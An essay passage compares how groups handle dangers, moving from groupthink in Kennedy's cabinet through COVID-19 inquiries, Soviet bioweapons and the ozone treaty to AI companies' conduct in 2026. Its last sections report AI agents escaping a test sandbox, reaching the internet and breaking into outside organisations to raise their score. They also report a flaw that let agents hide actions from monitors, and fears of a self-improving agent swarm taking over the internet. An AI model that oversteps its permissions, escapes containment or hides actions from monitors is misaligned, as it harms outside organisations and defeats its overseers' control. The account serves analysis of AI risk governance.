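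People who forecast existential risks have neither quick feedback nor close precedents to learn from. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that forecasting tournaments are therefore poorly suited to the subject, and add that short-term events that reliably indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find. AI forecasting systems face the same difficulty. Companies can improve a system by restricting it to old data, then repeatedly testing it on questions with known answers and adjusting it, but there are no past cases of human extinction to include in those tests.

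Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and another gives it 1%, both spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022. If an observer starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right, ten years without extinction should raise confidence in the optimist only from 50% to about 50.2%, because the pessimist also gave those ten years a more than 99% chance of passing safely.

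The tournaments still lend some support to the case for capable groups. Much of managing a dangerous technology involves answering ordinary short-term questions, such as whether a country will let inspectors in or a laboratory will finish a project this year, and better answers could prevent some bad decisions. But a cabinet, unlike a forecaster, also has to think of options, choose one and get people to carry it out. Researchers have studied how groups do this in real crises.

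### The same advisers, eighteen months apart

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them. President Kennedy and his advisers had approved the landing on several doubtful assumptions. For example, they believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas, but the mountains were about 80 miles away, across a swamp.

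The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy and his able advisers could have agreed to the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically, which he called groupthink. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had opposed the plan in writing but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push his objections any further because the president had made up his mind. Janis called someone who protects a leader from doubts in this way a "mindguard".

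In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Many of the same men advised Kennedy again, including the defence secretary Robert McNamara, the secretary of state Dean Rusk, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Kennedy's brother Robert. This time Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. The advisers split into smaller groups, which wrote rival plans and criticised each other's. They also brought in outside experts. Many of the advisers favoured an air strike at first, but over several days Kennedy and most of the others settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down.

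This comparison is attractive because the advisers' procedure changed a lot in eighteen months while their intelligence hardly changed, but other things changed too. By 1962 the advisers had a recent humiliation to learn from, and Kennedy had replaced the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 1961 they were approving a plan the CIA had already developed, whereas in 1962 they had to devise a response themselves. The psychologist Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy approved the landing largely for political reasons, because he did not want to look weak for cancelling an operation his predecessor had started. If Kramer is right, a freer discussion might not have stopped him.

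The advisers also did not know how dangerous the second crisis was. They were unaware that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The peaceful ending depended on Khrushchev, luck, and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, as well as on the quality of the discussion in Washington. Kennedy settled on the promise with a handful of advisers and kept it from the rest.

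### Nineteen crises

Two famous cases cannot establish a general rule, so Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth looked for one in a larger sample. Their 1987 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* covers 19 international crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. From historical accounts, they scored each decision for seven defects:

- failing to consider a reasonable range of options
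- failing to consider the full range of objectives
- not examining the main costs and risks of the preferred option
- searching poorly for information
- interpreting the available information in a biased way
- not reconsidering options that the group had rejected earlier
- not working out how to carry out and monitor the decision, or what to do if it failed

Outside experts separately rated whether each crisis had helped or harmed American interests and whether it had eased or worsened international conflict. The number of defects in a decision correlated at 0.64 with harm to American interests and at 0.62 with increased conflict.

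These correlations are very strong for research on groups, and much stronger than the correlation of 0.26 between the c factor and group performance. A correlation of 0.64 means that defects and harm to American interests shared about 41% of their variation. But with only 19 crises, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be fairly modest.

The political scientist David Welch challenged the study in the same journal in 1989, using the missile crisis as his main example. Herek, Janis and Huth had given Kennedy's advisers a very good score, but Welch argued that newer evidence, including transcripts of meetings Kennedy had secretly recorded, showed a much more defective process. If he was right, the most celebrated success in the sample followed a poor process. Herek, Janis and Huth stood by their score and replied that Welch had made major errors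 and had misapplied their definitions, which counted only gross failures, not every departure from an ideal discussion.

Changing one case in 19 would not remove the correlation. The dispute is still worrying, because historians know more about the missile crisis than about almost any other. If informed people who have read its records disagree this much about how well the group deliberated, the scores for less documented crises may be quite unreliable.

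Political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow later built on this research in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), which analyses 39 foreign-policy decisions by nine administrations. They too found worse outcomes when the decision-making group had a poor structure or handled information badly. Situational pressures, such as a short deadline, seemed to matter less. These results fit Jost's finding that leaders whose advisers can reach them and challenge one another start fewer crises that fail.

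### Judging a decision after learning how it ended

People find it hard to judge a decision fairly once they know the result. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants read about a surgeon who chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

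Herek, Janis and Huth had different people rate the outcomes and the process, so one person's opinion could not determine both scores. But the people rating the process could still learn the outcomes from the histories they read, such as that the missile crisis ended peacefully. The historians also knew the outcomes, and a historian writing about a disaster will look for mistakes that nobody would bother to record after a success.

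A rough calculation shows how large hindsight bias would have to be to explain the relationship. Suppose that defects have no effect on outcomes, that their number varies between crises with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that half the crises end badly. If knowing the outcome makes coders see one extra defect in each bad crisis, the correlation between defects and bad outcomes will be about 0.32. To produce a correlation of 0.64, coders would have to see two and a half extra defects out of seven. Hindsight could therefore explain a good part of the relationship, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

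Some crises offer no good options, which could explain both a poor score and a poor result even if the coders were perfectly fair. A government in that position is likely to do badly, and its records may show few alternatives and little planning for failure because there was little to discuss.

An older study partly avoided the problem of hindsight by using documents written during the crises rather than historians' later opinions of how well anyone had deliberated. In a 1977 article, Peter Suedfeld and Tetlock compared official messages from five crises, scoring how far the writers recognised several sides of an issue and connected them. The messages were simpler in the crises that led to war, such as that of 1914, than in those that ended peacefully, such as the missile crisis. Simple thinking may not have caused the wars, because leaders who have already decided to fight may write more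 simply for that reason.

### Able people using different procedures

These studies of crises measured what groups did with information and options. None tested cabinet members' intelligence or measured their c factor. A group might overlook an option because its members could not think of it, because they were afraid to mention it or because nobody had asked them. All three would be scored as the same defect, though they need quite different remedies.

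Studies of intelligence in government have had to rely on indirect measures. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton estimated American presidents' IQs from biographical material and reported in 2006 that those with higher estimates tended to be rated better as leaders. These ratings cover a whole presidency. A president's reputation for success may also influence how intelligent his biographers make him seem.

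An effect of intelligence is hard to detect in the crisis studies, as in the forecasting tournament, because nearly everyone involved was very able. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy took part in the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, then advised President Johnson as he escalated the war in Vietnam, which Janis also attributed to groupthink. Their record shows that brilliant people can decide badly, but not whether a cabinet of ordinary ability would have chosen the blockade in 1962 if it had followed Kennedy's procedures.

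## What pandemics, biological weapons and the ozone layer show

Dangers other than diplomatic crises offer more varied evidence about what makes groups decide well. In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments faced the same virus with very different results. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four questions help to compare these cases:

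- Did the people who decided know of the danger?
- Was competent analysis available to them?
- Did someone gain by taking the risk?
- Would a different rule or structure have changed the outcome?

If nobody could work out what the danger was, greater ability might have helped. If experts had worked it out but the people in charge never heard them, or heard only one opinion, the decision-making structure was probably at fault. If the people in charge understood the danger but stood to gain from ignoring it, better analysis would have done little to stop them.

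### COVID-19: preparedness scores and deaths

In October 2019, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.0. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, Britain about 2,200 and New Zealand about 10.

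Countries are hard to compare fairly, though the ranking looks absurd beside these figures. New Zealand is a remote island state that could close its borders. Age also matters a great deal, because the virus was far deadlier to old people. In an invented example, the virus infects the same share of every age group and kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where 20% of people are over 65 then loses 1.08% of those infected, while one where 3% are over 65 loses about 0.25%. The older country's death rate is more than four times as high even if the two governments perform equally well. If the younger country also records only a third of its deaths, the gap appears to be thirteenfold.

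Under-reporting is a particular problem for judging the index, because countries with good laboratories and record-keeping record more of their deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues found that better-prepared countries had more complete data (*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, 2024). Raw figures therefore make preparedness look less useful than it was.

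Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to correct for these problems in 177 countries. They estimated how many people in each country caught COVID-19 up to September 2021 and what share of them died, allowing for deaths missing from official figures. They then adjusted for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as age, altitude, season and national income. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries in how deadly an infection was.

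After these adjustments, neither the Global Health Security Index nor any other preparedness score was meaningfully linked to infections or to the share of infected people who died. Trust between people, however, accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government for 7.4%. Countries where people perceived less corruption also had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13%. Neither kind of trust was linked to the death rate among infected people.

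Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to identify causes. They tested each factor separately, and societies with little trust also tend to have more corruption and inequality, so it is hard to know which of these matters. The study left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. The infection figures are model estimates, ranging from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

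Adjusting for income may also have hidden some of the benefit of preparedness, since rich countries tend to be better prepared. A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, which Ledesma also led, adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that produce the index, though this does not make the finding wrong. The scores probably do help predict excess deaths, but much less than their publishers had hoped.

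In their Lancet study, Bollyky and colleagues suggest that preparedness scores failed to predict infections because they leave out poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. A laboratory is of little use if ministers ignore its results. But the study's closest measure of governing ability, a rating of public service quality, had no significant link with infections either. The public's trust did, but trust is not an ability of the decision-makers, although they can earn or lose it.

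### How four British governments decided

Comparing governments within one country avoids some of these difficulties. During the pandemic, the British government set most health rules for England, while the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own. A public inquiry led by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, with the power to compel people to give evidence, has examined all four governments.

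*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that Britain was badly prepared for COVID-19, although many people in Britain and abroad had thought it one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, dealt with influenza, and paid too little attention to preventing its spread. The government virtually abandoned the strategy when the pandemic arrived. Officials had no testing and contact-tracing system that they could expand quickly. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough.

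Hallett also concluded that "groupthink" had often undermined the experts' advice. Civil Service World reports that, among the witnesses, the former prime minister David Cameron and two of his senior colleagues mentioned groupthink as part of the problem, while other former senior figures did not. The word may cover both the silenced doubts that Janis described and a blind spot that the whole group shares. Specialists who have spent their careers on influenza, for example, may all plan for influenza without having any doubts to suppress. A chairman who encourages dissent can draw out silenced doubts, but correcting a shared blind spot requires people with different experience.

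The inquiry reported on central decision-making in November 2025. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a statement accompanying the findings, Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late". All four UK governments knew early in 2020 that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill a great many people, but they did not act urgently. Hallett called February "a lost month". On 16 March the British government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Hallett said that ordering the lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

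A week matters so much because infections grow exponentially. If they double every four days, they multiply by about 3.4 in a week. But the figure of 23,000 comes from a model, and two critics of the inquiry, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that Hallett presented speculation as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They are right that the figure is uncertain, because the model depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown and how far they would have stayed at home without one. The number could be well off and the conclusion that delay led to more deaths would still stand, because a smaller epidemic is easier to stop.

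Hallett describes many of the scientists who advised ministers as world leaders in their fields. The weaknesses lay more in how the government chose and used them. Organisers tended to invite scientists they already knew, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's full report on central decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. One participant complained that modellers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group, and thought this made its advice less robust. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, cautioned that inviting every possible group would have left less time for debate. Departments also sent the scientists questions that were vague, or more detailed than the evidence could answer.

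In March 2020 the UK government set up four committees of ministers. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the one responsible for health care, so that committee was poorly placed to discover that his own department was overwhelmed. Michael Gove, another minister, told the Covid inquiry there was a danger in letting a department "mark its own homework". Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports the inquiry's finding that Hancock gave the prime minister's office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that the department's senior official did not correct it. People who emphasise organisational design would expect this kind of failure. The government replaced the committees within about three months.

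The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticises Boris Johnson, then prime minister, for often leaving the Cabinet to approve decisions that a few people had already made. The Cabinet did not discuss the first lockdown until after the public announcement. The inquiry suggests that if Johnson had involved the Cabinet properly, he might have found it easier to decide and might have acted earlier.

Autumn 2020 is a rough test of this idea because the four governments made decisions in different ways. The table draws on Hallett's statement and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

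| Government | Who made the main decisions | What happened in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| British government, for England | The prime minister and small groups of ministers | Weak restrictions, then a national lockdown on 5 November |
| Scotland | The first minister and a small group | Quick, strict local measures, and no nationwide lockdown that autumn |
| Wales | The full cabinet, mostly by consensus | A two-week lockdown 18 days after advice to tighten restrictions |
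| Northern Ireland | Ministers from rival parties, often in dispute | Four weeks of restrictions, despite advice that six were needed |

The inquiry most admired Wales's decision-making process, but from August to December Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations. Scotland's first minister often left her cabinet out of decisions, and Scottish cases rose more slowly. Four governments are too few to prove that open discussion does harm, and Wales differed from Scotland in other ways. But the comparison does not support the claim that involving the whole cabinet would have brought faster action.

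No foreign rival stood to gain from British delay, but ministers had reasons to put off restrictions. Lockdowns harmed businesses and schools immediately, while the deaths they prevented were uncertain and in the future. A minister who valued jobs and schooling more than Hallett did could reasonably have waited longer. Such priorities explain the delay less well if waiting led to longer lockdowns, as Hallett thinks it did.

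By autumn the governments also had far less excuse for being surprised. They had lived through one wave, they had better data and more tests, and scientists had predicted a second. Hallett called their repetition of the same mistakes "inexcusable". Because they had good advice and no rival to race against, the most plausible explanation for those mistakes is the judgement and organisation of the people in charge. This makes the British response unusually good evidence that the quality of a decision-making group matters. Those in charge seem to have lacked urgency, honesty about what departments could do and willingness to act before the evidence was complete, but nothing in the findings suggests that ministers with higher IQs would have had more of these qualities.

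The governments did eventually learn, but they prepared better for a danger they had already experienced than for one that scientists had only described. When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, they delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated. But they had no detailed plan for a variant that could evade the vaccines, even though advisers had repeatedly called this the biggest strategic risk. Hallett thinks the result would have been disastrous if the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones.

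### A secret weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme with ample ability and urgency. In 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to make them. In 1972, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

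*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, helped to persuade Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. The government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet biology had fallen behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades, and secret military work now offered scientists money, equipment and a chance to do modern research.

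Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, describes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) how he led work on a more potent form of anthrax. He and his colleagues knew how dangerous their weapons were. A more capable team would have made deadlier ones, which is the danger Persson and Savulescu see in improving science without improving motives.

The people running the programme knew much more about germs than about the United States. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed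 Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Nobody knows how much difference these reports made. People whose careers depended on the work may also have used American cheating as a convenient excuse to continue it.

If the belief was sincere, better analysis might have weakened the case for the programme. But a Soviet analyst would have struggled to prove that the Americans had stopped, because the convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and so ran little risk of any penalty. In the arms race example, where a state gains 10 by cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to deter a state that had a one in a hundred chance of being caught.

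Inspections would have made cheating harder, though perhaps not impossible. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory is easier to hide than a missile base. United Nations inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but took until 1995 to make the government admit it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

The Soviet programme also killed people at home. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Alibek, who heard the story from others, says that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note, but their supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook. The next shift started the machinery without a filter. If this is what happened, a simple rule requiring workers to check the filter before starting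 the machinery would have saved those lives. It would not have stopped the programme, which, according to Alibek, moved production of anthrax weapons to Kazakhstan.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, heard Soviet doctors give this explanation in 1988 and judged it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he was able to take a team to the city, where they interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where people had been in early April. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and farm animals had died farther out along the same line. The team published this evidence in *Science* in 1994. Access to the city, rather than greater intelligence, allowed Meselson to correct his earlier judgment.

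### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy the stratospheric ozone that protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are cheap, safe to handle and very stable. They are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down until they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Because CFCs last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them, so it would have been very risky to wait and see.

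This early warning depended on exceptional scientific skill, but the discovery of the ozone hole depended more on patient measurement. In 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by about 40%. None of the leading models had predicted such a loss. A NASA satellite had also measured it, but the software had flagged the readings as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them. Farman's team found the hole because the survey had measured ozone from the same place since the 1950s.

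Thirteen years passed between the warning and an international limit on CFCs. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already available and cheap. Demand for other uses kept growing, and manufacturers argued that the science was too uncertain to justify more rules. In March 1985, countries meeting in Vienna agreed to do research and cooperate, but did not commit to cuts. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, although research flights that month were collecting strong evidence of this.

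By then, the manufacturers' interests had changed. DuPont, the largest, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies also feared that their government would act alone again and leave foreign competitors free to sell CFCs, so they preferred a treaty to an American law. European producers, who exported much of their output, resisted longer. Substitutes turned out cheaper than many users had expected. Some electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or not clean them at all.

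National interest also favored the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett reports the American government's estimates of what the treaty's cuts were worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States makes the cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

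Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value a life and how far ahead they look. But the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so even a very large error would not have changed the advice. Unlike the states in the arms race, the United States did better by cutting its own use of ozone-depleting chemicals whatever other countries did, and it needed a treaty mainly to increase that benefit.

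These estimates were also a product of analysis. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration, where some officials opposed a strong treaty. Officials needed this kind of analysis to see what the country stood to gain.

Other countries had less to gain or were tempted to let others make the cuts. The negotiators therefore banned trade in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. This made joining more attractive as membership grew. For example, a country that saves 5 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for every ten members will join once there are more than 50 members. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. China and India still held back until 1990, when richer members agreed to create a fund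 to help pay for the change. Members also agreed that year to phase out the main CFCs completely.

The treaty also benefited because cheating can be detected by sampling the air far away, whereas a Soviet anthrax factory could not have been found that way. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

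Scientific skill was essential to the success, because without Molina and Rowland nobody would have known to look for a danger. But governments did not agree on international cuts until thirteen years after the warning, once substitutes were in sight and the costs looked small. The trade rules and the fund then brought in countries that might have stayed out. Designing those rules also took skill, though of a different kind from the scientists'.

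### The answers side by side

| Question | COVID-19 in Britain, 2020 | Soviet biological weapons | The ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people who decided know of the danger? | They knew the worst case but did not act as if it were likely | Yes, but they misjudged what the Americans were doing | Yes, from 1974, though its size was uncertain |
| Was competent analysis available? | Yes, from a narrow range of experts and with poor early data | Yes about germs, but much less about American intentions | Yes, though the models missed the Antarctic hole |
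| Did someone gain by taking the risk? | No rival did, but ministers could put off immediate costs | Yes, the armed forces and scientists, and the state if its rival was cheating | Yes, CFC makers and users, until substitutes were in sight |
| Would a different rule or structure have changed the outcome? | Probably, but the four governments give mixed evidence about which | Perhaps, if inspectors had been able to enter the laboratories | Yes, trade rules and the fund probably widened membership |

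Hindsight affects every row, especially the last, because nobody can rerun events under another rule. The inquiry knew how the pandemic had turned out when it judged what ministers should have done in February 2020. In 1976, American health officials saw a new swine influenza at an army base, feared a pandemic and persuaded President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, some developed a rare paralysing illness, and the pandemic never came. Critics treated the programme as a fiasco, although the officials had shown the readiness to act early that Hallett found missing in 2020.

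The choice of cases matters just as much. The Soviet programme is well known because some of its scientists defected and the state that hid it collapsed, so a government that kept its secret better would not appear in the table. Dangers that officials removed quietly, before anyone wrote about them, are missing too. Three different cases could easily make incentives look less important, or ability more important. All three dangers also left people time to recover from mistakes. British governments had a chance to do better in the second wave, and the ozone layer is slowly healing.

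## What the companies building advanced AI show

Several people who run the leading AI companies say publicly that their product could cause a catastrophe. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". According to Quartz, he thought it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems were mature enough to use it. Anthropic and its rivals also compete hard for talented researchers. If technology were dangerous mainly because the people in charge were unintelligent or unaware of the risk, these companies should handle it unusually well.

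The AI companies' conduct in 2026 can test that idea only roughly. Nobody has measured the collective intelligence of an AI company's board or safety team, and brilliant individuals may still form a mediocre group. There is also no company of ordinary ability building similar systems under the same pressure, or equally able company building them without rivals, to compare them with. The record shows what these people did and what they said was stopping them, but not how much safer a more intelligent company would have been. Much of it also comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to make their decisions look good.

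### A pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that general commitment.

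Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The danger depends on what all developers do. The company argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

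Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety. Anthropic would then wait until it could make an equally convincing case. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation in which the model in *Racing to the precipice* predicts the most danger.

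Anthropic still sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, but says it cannot commit to doing all of it alone. This is clear support for people who blame incentives. But Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a prediction about its rivals, before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. A company that wants to escape a burdensome promise can also easily blame the competition.

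In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also cited the difficulty of measuring risk. It says that some models had clearly come close to its danger thresholds, but its staff often could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case when it asked other companies and governments to act. Better measurement might therefore have made cooperation easier, even though Anthropic emphasised competition as the obstacle.

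The old pledge also had a design weakness, because Anthropic could release itself from it. The company's chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and its own board approves them. One board member described the earlier approach as tying themselves to the mast, as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, but Odysseus had a crew with orders not to release him. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May.

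### Employees and a chief executive ask for help

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They requested an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" this would take (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the idea as a company, and said that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to slow it (statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

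The signers already understood the danger. Some had a say in how fast their own company moved, but none had authority over the other companies. The statement is still limited evidence that incentives are the main problem. Signing it required little sacrifice, and it called for the ability to slow down later, which is much easier to support than slowing down now. Some of the tools for slowing down are also technical, so capable people have to invent them.

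Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at OpenAI had attacked outside targets during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

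He proposed three steps. The first, which was the only one Anthropic could take alone, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He noted that the law makes some of these agreements difficult without government support. Able and willing executives might therefore be unable to coordinate even if they trusted one another. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

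Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, researchers lack understanding, and competition leaves them too little time to gain it. If he is right, companies would need to slow down and use the time for this research, because a slowdown alone would only postpone the danger, and without one the research might finish too late.

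Agreements between states to limit AI would be hard to verify. Amodei takes the SALT treaties, which limited Soviet and American missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody watching a data centre from outside can tell whether its computers are building a better AI or helping people with recipes. It adds that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. AI is more like the Soviet anthrax factories than like CFCs in how hard it is to check from outside.

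Other critics question Amodei's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules he proposes would protect large companies such as Anthropic from new competitors that could not afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

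A leading company does gain from a rule that holds every company in place. That doesn't make the rule bad, since DuPont also had commercial reasons for preferring an ozone treaty to an American law. It is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write the rule, and Amodei himself asks for government regulation. But governments may not be capable of writing it well. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

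### Tests that reached outside organisations

The July incident began in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

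A wrong setting is an ordinary organisational failure. To avoid it, the companies needed someone to check the setting, but they did not need better scientists. The incidents partly fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents, because staff did not foresee how the parts of a complicated system would combine. Such flaws are more dangerous with AI agents than in most machinery, because an agent trying to complete a task may try one route after another until it finds a gap.

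OpenAI's remedies were also mostly organisational. It blocked internet access during training and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting systems down. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws. In a pilot review, two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the groups had not verified this.

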